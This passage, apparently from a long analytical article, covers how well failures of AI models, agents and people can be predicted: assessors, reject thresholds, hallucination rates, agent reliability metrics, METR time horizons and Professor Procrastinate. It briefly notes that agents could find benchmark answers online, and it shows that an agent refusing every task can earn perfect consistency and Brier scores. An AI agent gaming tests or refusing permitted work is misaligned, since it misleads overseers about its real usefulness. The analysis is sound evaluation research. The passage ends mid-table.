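Kandul and colleagues note that the students did better than the 50% they would have scored by tossing a coin. But 60% of the recorded landings succeeded, so anyone who said "success" every time would have been right 60% of the time. With the operator known, the students' overall score on the network was

0.6 × 61.6% + 0.4 × 54.2% = 58.6%

When the operator was not known, the figure was 58.2%. By this measure, they had no skill at predicting the network but some skill at predicting the person, for whom the same calculation gives 68.2% and 65.8%.

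The comparison is a little harsh, because nobody had told the students that 60% of the landings succeeded, and most of their own attempts had crashed. Their guesses also carried some information. When they knew the operator, they said "success" for 61.6% of the network's successes and 45.8% of its failures. Those shares would have been equal if they had been guessing blindly. Bayes' rule converts the shares into the chance that a landing succeeds, given a student's guess.

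| | Student says "success" | Student says "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| Network flying | 67% | 52% |
| Person flying | 75% | 41% |

When students predicted that the network would crash, it still landed slightly more than half the time, so someone betting on the network would do better to ignore them and always bet on success. When the person was flying, predictions of failure were right 59% of the time, so they were worth following.

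A supervisor who can abort a landing should do so whenever the chance of a crash is above *c*, where *c* is the harm from aborting as a fraction of the harm from a crash. For the network, the chance of a crash is 33% after a student predicts success and 48% after a student predicts failure. The student's prediction therefore changes her decision only if *c* is between 0.33 and 0.48. If *c* is lower, she should abort every landing, and if it is higher, she should abort none. For the person, the range is wider, from 0.25 to 0.59.

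The experiment covered only one game, and the students never found out which of their guesses were right. With feedback, they might have learned fairly quickly what a successful slide looks like. The workers who saw Marvin's mistakes did learn to predict them, at least when the mistakes followed a simple rule.

### Questions that look easy

A user of a language model usually has to predict whether it will fail from how hard the question looks, because she can't watch half of an answer and guess how it will end. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works for 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The questions involved addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. The researchers gave each question a difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people they expected to fail it,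 and used 15 phrasings for each subject. They sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant, with the last covering both refusals and replies that didn't answer the question.

Larger models and models with extra training to follow instructions gave more correct answers. All the models did worse as questions got harder for people, so human difficulty helped somewhat in predicting failures. But the models also failed on very easy questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, although it was almost perfect on easy science questions. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the user typed "3913 + 92 =".

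The newer models also avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers instead. People who checked the answers frequently missed the errors. When a model avoids a question, the user can see that she needs another source. She may not see this when the answer is wrong but plausible, just as she may not notice that a hard drive has returned the wrong data instead of stopping.

The paper's title can mislead because Zhou and colleagues call a model reliable if its errors follow a pattern that people can understand and adjust to, which is closer to predictability. The newer models were more reliable when measured by the share of correct answers. The earliest models failed at simple sums so regularly that nobody used them as calculators. People will give more sums to a model that usually adds correctly, and they won't expect its occasional mistakes.

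### What people infer from one answer

People also judge a model by the answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of these judgments. A participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Most people didn't revise it when the questions were paired at random, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those.

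They also give an example of how a better model can do worse in use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. After trying both, a user gives the first model only arithmetic but trusts the second with all of mathematics. The second model can answer every question the first can and more, but the user sees it make more mistakes.

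Suppose she has 100 questions of each kind. She gets 100 right answers from the first model, and 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones from the second. She is worse off with the second only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right answer helps her.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they compared real models on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but the largest did worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because people became overconfident after seeing them succeed. The comparison used a program that imitated how participants revised their expectations, not people using the models. It is also weak evidence about experienced users, since each revision followed a single answer from an unnamed model.

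### What has changed since 2024

The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes on exam-style questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026), for example, reports nearly perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The remaining errors were mostly on questions that required reasoning with probabilities or concerned knowledge that is still changing. A geneticist could expect both kinds of question to be difficult, so in this subject the questions that are hard for models seem to match those that are hard for people fairly well.

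Models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so a doctor who asks a second model for confirmation may get the same mistake again. Rarer errors also make it easier to predict that a model will be right, but no easier to find the exceptions.

### How an assessor works

An assessor can learn from thousands of a model's answers. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers and record which it gets right. They then describe each question as a list of numbers, called features, and train the assessor, a second program, to estimate the model's chance of success from those features. Finally, they test the assessor on questions it hasn't seen.

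Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did this for 15 language models and 16,108 questions. Their features describe what each question demands. A language model rates the question from 0 to 5 or more on each of 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question is. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, which is easier when the question offers four options than when it leaves a blank.

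The assessor is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers tested it in three ways. In the first, they split the questions into ten parts and tested the assessor on each part after training it on the other nine. In the second, they held back whole tasks from training, and in the third, whole benchmarks (published collections of test questions). The averages in the table give more weight to the more accurate models. A discrimination of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

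| What the assessor had not seen | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The individual questions | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| The tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| The benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The researchers also trained a language model to predict success directly from the text of the question. It distinguished successes from failures as well as the random forest did on familiar tasks, but its calibration error was about four times as large and it did slightly worse on new tasks, at 0.79. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model it predicted, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip, not counting the work of rating the questions.

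On new benchmarks, discrimination fell most for models that reason at length before answering, by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the training questions, which don't cover every combination of demands and include few questions hard enough for the best models. If they are right, a broader set of questions should help. For now, the assessor is weaker when a user gives a strong model an unfamiliar kind of work, which is when she would most like to have one.

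Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web page about this research, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The figure probably comes from the 2025 paper, where discrimination for GPT-4o was 0.88 on familiar tasks. But discrimination is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so someone who always forecast success would have been right 71% of the time, with a discrimination of only 0.5.

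### From a forecast to a safe operating range

To use an assessor, someone has to choose a rejection threshold, the lowest forecast at which the model may answer. Questions with forecasts below the threshold go to a person or another model. Suppose a well-calibrated assessor sorts 1,000 questions into four groups.

| Forecast chance of success | Questions | Right answers | Error rate if the model answers this group and those above |
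|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 5% |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 11% |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 18% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 24% |

An office that tolerates errors in up to 20% of answers can let the model handle the top three groups, which hold 90% of the questions. If the office tolerates only 10%, the safe range shrinks to 40% of the questions. At 2%, there is no safe range, even though the model gets 76% of the questions right.

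*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) ranks pairs of models and assessors by the size of this range. Ranking the assessors alone would put a model that always fails at the top, because its failures are easy to predict. Such a model has no safe range, so it can't win when pairs are ranked. *PredictaBoard* also withholds the model's answer from the assessor. This avoids running the model on questions it will fail, and it prevents a persuasive wrong answer from swaying the assessor.

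The study tested 12 simple assessors on each of 41 language models, for a total of 492 pairs. The assessors' features were numerical summaries of the question's wording. Most did about as well as guessing, and the best reached a discrimination of about 0.7. The best pairs had a reasonably large safe range at a tolerance of 20%, but that tolerance isn't very demanding, since the best model is right 75% of the time. The range shrank sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every assessor at tolerances stricter than 5%.

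Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the worst predictions from one of the best pairs, which used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Among the questions GPT-4o got wrong, the five on which the assessor had been most confident of success were short, and many looked straightforward. Among those GPT-4o got right, the five on which the assessor had least expected success were very long, and many were about law or engineering. Five examples of each are too few to prove much, but people would probably have made the same mistakes.

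A tolerance for the average error rate can also admit questions that the model shouldn't answer. In the example above, the 20% tolerance admits 200 questions on which the model has a 40% chance of being wrong, because easier questions bring the average down. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −4 and a rejected question scores 0. Answering the top three groups then scores 740 − 4 × 160 = 100, while answering only the top two scores 620 − 4 × 80 = 300.

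The office would do better to set its threshold by the stakes on a single question. If a wrong answer loses *k* times what a right answer gains, answering pays only when

p > k / (k + 1)

For *k* = 4, the threshold is 80%. The same formula gives the 80% threshold for accepting Marvin's advice and the five-sixths threshold for using the invoice machines. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach, known as the reject option, to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. The formula assumes well-calibrated forecasts, but an assessor's calibration is worse on unfamiliar questions.

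### Refusing to answer

A language model can also reject a problem itself by declining to answer. A refusal gives the user less information than a stated confidence, but it is hard to overlook. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a prompt that gives 1 point for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot solve". These stakes put the threshold for answering at 90%, and the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is at least that confident. A model that badly overestimates its chance of success can follow this instruction and still answer too often.

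Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all the questions it didn't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

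How much this matters to a user also depends on how often the model is right. If it answers a share *a* of all questions correctly and has a hallucination rate *h*, the share of its answers that are right is

a / (a + h(1 − a))

The last column of the table applies this formula to an imaginary test on which every model gets half the questions right.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Failures marked by a refusal | Share of answers that would be right |
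|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 89% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 41% | 63% |

On that test, the four models would have the same success rate but differ greatly in how often they warned the user of a failure. Someone who can look up the answer elsewhere would prefer Argon. Someone who can check any answer without effort might not care, and could even prefer a model that guesses, since some guesses will be right.

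The hallucination rate shouldn't be used on its own to rank models, because a model can lower it by declining questions it would have got right. Suppose a model answers 60 questions in 100 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 20 out of the 40 it didn't get right, or 50%. If it also declined 40 of the questions it had been getting right, the rate would fall to 20 out of 80, or 25%, even though the user would get 40 fewer right answers and just as many wrong ones.

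### Can theory predict errors that look senseless?

In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) argue that many errors that look senseless to people can be predicted from how the models work. A model learns statistical patterns from its training data and produces the output those patterns make most likely, which may not be true.

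Their main example is a changed version of an old riddle. In the usual version, a boy's father has died in an accident, and a surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he is my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The changed version states that the surgeon is the boy's father, then asks how the surgeon is related to him. A language model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, and explained that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are men. The model had learned from the many versions of the original riddle on the web.

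This explanation of the error is convincing, and it suggests how to find more errors like it. Someone who understood it could take another famous riddle, change the fact that determines the answer, and predict that a model that fails will give the original riddle's answer. That person would be predicting how the model fails, which most users probably couldn't do.

Predicting whether a particular model will fail on a particular riddle is harder. If the model had correctly answered "the father", the same theory could have explained that too, because the question makes "father" a likely answer. A proper test would need predictions written down in advance, for changed riddles and for unfamiliar ones of similar difficulty. Stadelmann and colleagues don't report such a test, and they say it is technically difficult to predict whether an output is correct. Their argument therefore supports predicting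 some kinds of error, but not when they will occur.

Users can sometimes predict when a system will fail from what they know about the world. In another of the paper's examples, a military system gives high priority to a site because it resembles places linked to hostile activity in earlier conflicts. An officer knows that the site has become a civilian supply depot since the developers collected the training data, so she can expect the system to misjudge it. The errors in medical genetics on knowledge that is still changing fit this explanation. An assessor trained on old questions could easily miss such a case, because its data would not include the change.

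The paper overstates an error rate. It describes a program that inspects images and is right about 95% of them. If an item needs 30 images, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%, and the paper concludes that users should expect a wrong overall result every time. By that figure, about one item in five would have no mistakes. The calculation also assumes that errors on different images are independent. If the program instead failed on all the images of certain items, perhaps because they were badly lit, it would make mistakes on only 5% of items.

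Stadelmann and colleagues also say that a model doesn't know whether its output is right and will report any result with optimistic confidence. The AA-Omniscience results are evidence against this as a general rule. A model with no information about its own errors could still lower its hallucination rate by declining questions at random. But if it could answer half of them correctly, it would have to decline about 92% of them to reach a rate of 4%, and it would lose about 92% of its right answers.

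## AI agents on office tasks: is predictability part of reliability?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a booking system, to work through a task in many steps. When it fails, it may not only give a wrong answer but also take a wrong action, such as refunding the wrong customer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that success rate alone isn't enough to judge whether an agent is fit for use. They divide reliability into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. On this view, an agent that can detect when it is likely to fail is more reliable than one that can't, even if both fail equally often.

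### How the researchers tested the agents

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve finding and combining information from websites and files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

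Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, injected faults into about one tool call in five, and changed the format of the data. Another language model judged whether the agents had broken rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before opening an account.

After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. It could then consider any errors it had run into, but it might already have taken an action such as issuing a refund. The researchers chose this method because users usually can't see the internal workings of commercial models. One objection, raised in a review on PREreview, a site for comments on early versions of papers, is that the wording of the question can change the confidence a model reports.

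### The formulas

Let *p̂* be the share of an agent's five runs on a task that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

For predictability, let *c* be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let *y* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The three measures are

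calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

discrimination = share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher *c*

Brier measure = 1 − average of (c − y)²

To measure calibration, the researchers sort the *N* results into groups by stated confidence. Group *b* has *n_b* results, a success rate of *ȳ_b* and an average confidence of *c̄_b*. The Brier measure is 1 minus the usual Brier score, so higher is better. The usual convention for discrimination counts a tie as half.

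Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier measure. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

### Two years of small gains

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Agents handled faulty tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

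Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but most models' stated confidence was still almost no help in deciding which results to accept. On GAIA, discrimination didn't improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online version of the results, still listed the same 15 agents in late November 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the tracker has no results for any model released after May. The researchers have blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including copies of the benchmark on the web.

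Reliability rises slowly partly because the overall score has limited room to vary. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of that score, and every agent scores at least 0.84 on it, so a large gain in accuracy could hardly produce an equally large gain in the overall score.

### Better calibrated, but no better at picking out failures

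Suppose an old agent and two new ones each attempt 100 tasks, and the user has time to check 40 results. She checks the ones with the lowest stated confidence, or picks at random if the agent gives every result the same confidence.

| Agent | Successes | Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier measure | Failures she finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | 90% on every task | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 20 of 50 |
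| New, uniform | 80 | 80% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 8 of 20 |
| New, varied | 80 | 100% on 60 tasks, 50% on 40 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 20 of 20 |

The uniform agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 20 tasks it failed. With this agent, as with the old one, the user is checking 40% of the results at random, so she finds 40% of the failures. She finds all of the varied agent's failures.

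An agent's calibration can improve even if the confidence it reports stays the same. If the uniform agent had kept stating 90% on every task, its calibration would still have risen from 0.60 to 0.90 because it succeeded more often. Some of the improvement in recent models may have happened this way.

An agent that reports 100% confidence on every task has a Brier measure equal to its accuracy. Three of the four most reliable agents on the tracker have Brier measures close to their accuracies, at 0.80, 0.81 and 0.80 compared with 79.0%, 80.0% and 79.1%. The most accurate of the three has a discrimination of 0.54, barely better than guessing. The agent with the highest overall reliability is less accurate, at 74.6%, but has a discrimination of 0.75.

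At least 12 of the 15 agents predicted their own success less accurately than a forecaster who always stated the agent's success rate would have. For an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks, always stating 80% gives a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), while the agent's own confidence scored 0.19. The comparison favours the forecaster a little, since nobody had told the agents how often they succeed.

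### A track record predicts better than the agent's own confidence

The failures are much easier to predict for someone who has seen the agent attempt the same task before. Outcome consistency measures this, because

(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

and the average of p(1 − p) is the best possible Brier score for a forecaster who knows the agent's chance of success, *p*, on each task. The most accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.85, so this average is (1 − 0.85)/4, or about 0.04. Five runs understate it by a fifth on average, and correcting for that gives about 0.05.

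| Forecast for the most accurate agent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The agent's own confidence | 0.19 |
| Its overall success rate, every time | 0.16 |
| Its success rate on the task in question | about 0.05 |

Most of this agent's failures therefore occur on the same tasks each time, but its stated confidence does little to identify them. An office that gives an agent the same kinds of request every week can record which ones it fails. That record is less useful for new kinds of request, where the office may have only the agent's stated confidence to go on.

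### A perfect score for an agent that nearly always fails

Suppose an agent answers every request by saying that it can't help and that its chance of success is zero. It fails every run, so its outcome consistency is (0 − 1)² = 1. Its confidence and outcome are always 0, so its Brier measure is also 1. Discrimination is undefined because there are no successes to compare with the failures, and the robustness ratio is 0/0.

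An agent of this kind can get a high overall score without causing a division by zero. Suppose another agent solves only one of the 165 GAIA tasks, but solves it every time, however the researchers word it and whichever tools break. It refuses the other 164 in the same way every time, and its confidence is always correct. Its success rate is 0.6%, but every measure is defined and equals 1.

No real agent is like this, but some show a milder form of the effect. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of an agent that succeeds on 62.2%. Some agents were also more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they failed those tasks every time.

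Rabanser and colleagues intend these measures to supplement accuracy. If two agents are equally accurate, the one that fails on the same tasks each time is easier to fix, and it is easier to avoid assigning it those tasks. They argue that being highly capable makes an agent automatically reliable only when its accuracy reaches 100%.

These are good reasons to measure consistency and predictability, and to measure both separately from accuracy. The Brier measure doesn't make that separation, because an overconfident agent can raise its score just by succeeding more often.

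### Does failing predictably count as reliable?

By the classical engineering definition, an agent that refuses every task has a reliability of 0, even if it is honest about refusing, because it never performs its intended function. Doyle and colleagues and the ICRC also distinguish failing predictably from not failing.

Rabanser and colleagues know this definition but think it can't yet be applied to AI agents. People don't agree on what counts as a failure when an agent gets the right result by breaking a rule. Nobody can list all the requests an agent will receive, and the websites and software it uses keep changing. They therefore offer their measures as a working substitute and say they are not redefining reliability.

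These difficulties apply to any measure of an agent's performance. An office that handles refunds can define a correct refund, collect a month of requests and count how many the agent handles correctly. Like any success rate, the result holds only for similar requests.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, stay closer to the classical definition but count some refusals as successes. They call it reliable behaviour when an agent detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person instead of inventing an answer. This makes sense if people rely on the agent either to do the job or to say that it can't.

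Much of the disagreement goes away once people state what they rely on the agent to do. One office may rely on its agent to complete refunds, while another relies on its agent never to issue a wrong refund without warning. An agent that refuses every request is 0% reliable by the first standard and 100% reliable by the second. Both figures are correct, and neither requires counting predictability as part of reliability.

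The choice of words matters most when someone must act on a single number. Two agents on the tracker have an overall reliability of 0.76, but one succeeds on 27.6% of tasks and the other on 46.7%. A manager who mistook 0.76 for a success rate would expect 760 correct results from 1,000 similar tasks and get 276 or 467. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies require minimum scores before they let an agent work unsupervised. If a company set a minimum only for the overall score, an agent could pass while failing most of its tasks.

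Using "reliability" only for the success rate also has a drawback, because developers have little reason to improve an agent's warnings if buyers ask only how often it succeeds. Buyers can avoid this by asking for a predictability score as well. Reporting the two separately keeps all the information that Rabanser and colleagues collected and prevents a good score on one from offsetting a bad score on the other. It also avoids having to choose weights, which the PREreview reviewer points out should differ between, say, a bank and a research assistant.

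### Predicting failure from the length of the task

Rabanser and colleagues test whether an agent can predict its own failures. Someone else can also predict those failures from the task, most simply from how long it would take a person.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses task length to measure progress in AI. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to each agent's success rate at different task lengths. The length at which the curve passes 50% is the agent's time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, however long the agent takes. Most of the tasks are in software engineering.

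The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for other lengths. If *T* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of the task, then

chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

This is the constant-hazard model used for hard drives, with the time a human would need for the task in place of the drive's age. It would hold if a task were a series of steps, the agent had the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of steps, and one failure ruined the whole task. Doubling the task's length would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

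Solving the formula for *t* gives the longest task on which the agent reaches a given success rate *q*:

t = T × log₂(1/q)

This is 0.32*T* for 80%, 0.15*T* for 90% and 0.014*T* for 99%. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to 19 minutes, and 99% success only on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

### How well the half-life model fits

Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, despite having one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 instead of the predicted 0.32. By March 2026, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR's estimates for the same model were about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. Because the ratio moved from below the prediction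 to above it, this model is weak evidence for or against the curves.

The formula clearly failed for people. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours. The actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, but that is the figure for six hours.)

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard for AI agents too. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general curve,

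chance of success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original formula. If *k* is below 1, the success rate falls faster at first and more slowly later. Hamilton found that *k* was about 0.6 for AI agents, significantly below 1 for each agent, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what this means for a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
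|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The difference matters most for anyone who needs very high reliability. With *k* at 0.6, the longest task on which this agent succeeds 99% of the time takes a person about three seconds instead of 52. Ord adds that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. The data include too few tasks that short to show which curve is right.

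Estimates for newer models also depend on the assumed hazard. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for that model. If the hazard is constant, this implies a 50% horizon of 9.6 hours and a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. If the hazard falls over the course of a task, with *k* at 0.6, it implies a 50% horizon of about 20 hours and a 99% horizon of about one minute.

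### Does the risk really fall as a task goes on?

A *k* below 1 may mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Similarly, a fleet of hard drives seems to get safer when the bad drives fail first. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and 15 minutes on hard ones, and half the tasks of every length are easy. It will succeed on 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 45% at one hour would give only 4% at four hours. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

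Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like these can't show a falling hazard, however precisely anyone measures them. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, since the agent must complete two hours' worth of steps either way. If both one-hour runs succeed more often than the single two-hour run, the hazard is rising within tasks.

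Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no sign of a falling hazard, and for several of the strongest agents the results pointed to a rising one. But the test assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked this assumption by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, a chain of simple calculations in which each step used the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions.

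METR's data can't show whether agents fail more often on long tasks because they become more likely to fail as they go along or because long tasks are harder from the start. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how often an agent will complete tasks of a given length.

### What length leaves open

Task length is a good guide to the success rate over METR's full range of tasks, but not between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that longer tasks within that range were hardly any harder. By contrast, Ord's formula predicts that the success rate of an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes falls from 95% to 50% over the same range.

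Predictions for long tasks are also uncertain because the human times for most of those tasks are estimates. When METR (2026) released a new version of the test in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In a March note, METR (2026) said that one possible correction would lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but that anything from no reduction to 60% was plausible. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart of time horizons ended with Claude Mythos in May.

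Even a perfect curve would predict only the success rate for tasks of a given length. A manager who gives 100 one-hour tasks to an agent with a one-hour horizon can expect about 50 successes, but she can't tell from the curve which tasks will succeed, because it predicts the same 50% chance for each.

Much of what she can't predict from a task's length depends on the task itself rather than on luck. If success depended only on length and chance, the agent would have always succeeded or always failed in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that it did so in 83%. She could therefore often learn more from a single trial run of a task than from the task's length, if she could check the result.

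This also affects how she should handle long tasks. On the constant-hazard model, an agent with a one-hour horizon needs 16 attempts on average to complete a four-hour task, which is equivalent to 64 hours of human work. If she splits the task into four one-hour parts, checks each and repeats the failures, the agent needs two attempts per part on average, equivalent to eight hours. Zhao's experiment gives some support for splitting. When the model started the second half of the chain from the correct intermediate result, its error rate fell back to about what it was on a short task.

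But the eight-hour figure is right only if each new attempt has a 50% chance of success regardless of earlier failures, and the unanimous runs suggest that this is often not the case. If the agent has failed at the same part twice, she should probably give that part to a person.

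## A reviewer who knows he will not finish: predicting and trusting people

If an AI agent keeps failing at part of a task, a manager may give that part to a person, but people often fail predictably too. The best-known example in philosophy is Professor Procrastinate, from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites him to review a book. He is the best person to do it and has the time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. That would be the worst outcome, because the book might get no review. If he declines, someone less suitable will review it.

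Nothing outside him would stop him from writing, and he isn't incapable of it. He also knows what he is like. Should he accept?

### Two answers

Actualists judge each option by what would actually happen if he chose it, so they say he should decline. Possibilists look for the best course of action open to him over time and say he ought to take every step of it, so he should accept and then write. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides can agree about what he is able to do. They disagree about whether he should plan around his own future choices.

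Possibilism can require someone to do something that will lead to disaster. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, imagine a doctor, Stella, whose patient needs two injections. Both together would cure him, the first alone would kill him, and with neither he would stay ill. After giving the first, Stella would freely choose not to give the second, but possibilism still requires her to give the first because she could give both.

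Possibilists reply that Stella also has a conditional duty to give neither injection, given that she won't give the second. They can add that a colleague should advise her to give neither, even though they think this advice is false. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares this to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. This explains what the colleague should say, but it helps Stella less, because she knows as much about herself as the colleague does and still has to decide whether to pick up the first syringe.

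Actualism has trouble with people whose future choices are very bad. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but he wouldn't. Actualism implies he ought to kill one person today. One death is better than ten, but he would do the killing in either case, and he could choose not to.

### How likely does he have to be to write it?

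Jackson and Pargetter stipulate that Procrastinate would not write the review. A real reviewer is usually less certain. Suppose a written review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that he writes the review once he has accepted, accepting is worth 10*p* on average, which is better than declining only if *p* is above one half.

In general, if the three outcomes are worth *w* (written), *d* (declined) and *u* (unwritten), accepting pays when

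p > (d − u) / (w − u)

Cohen and Timmerman defend a rule of this kind. They argue that a free choice requires an open future, so there is no fact yet about what Procrastinate would freely do, only a probability. In their view, he ought to choose whichever immediate act has the higher expected value. A reviewer who disagrees and thinks there is such a fact, but doesn't know it, can use the same calculation because he also has to work with a probability.

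The rule also helps explain why actualism seems right in some cases and possibilism in others. The table adds two versions of Stella's choice, with invented values.

| Situation | Both steps | Neither step | First step only | Chance of the second step needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book review | 10 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
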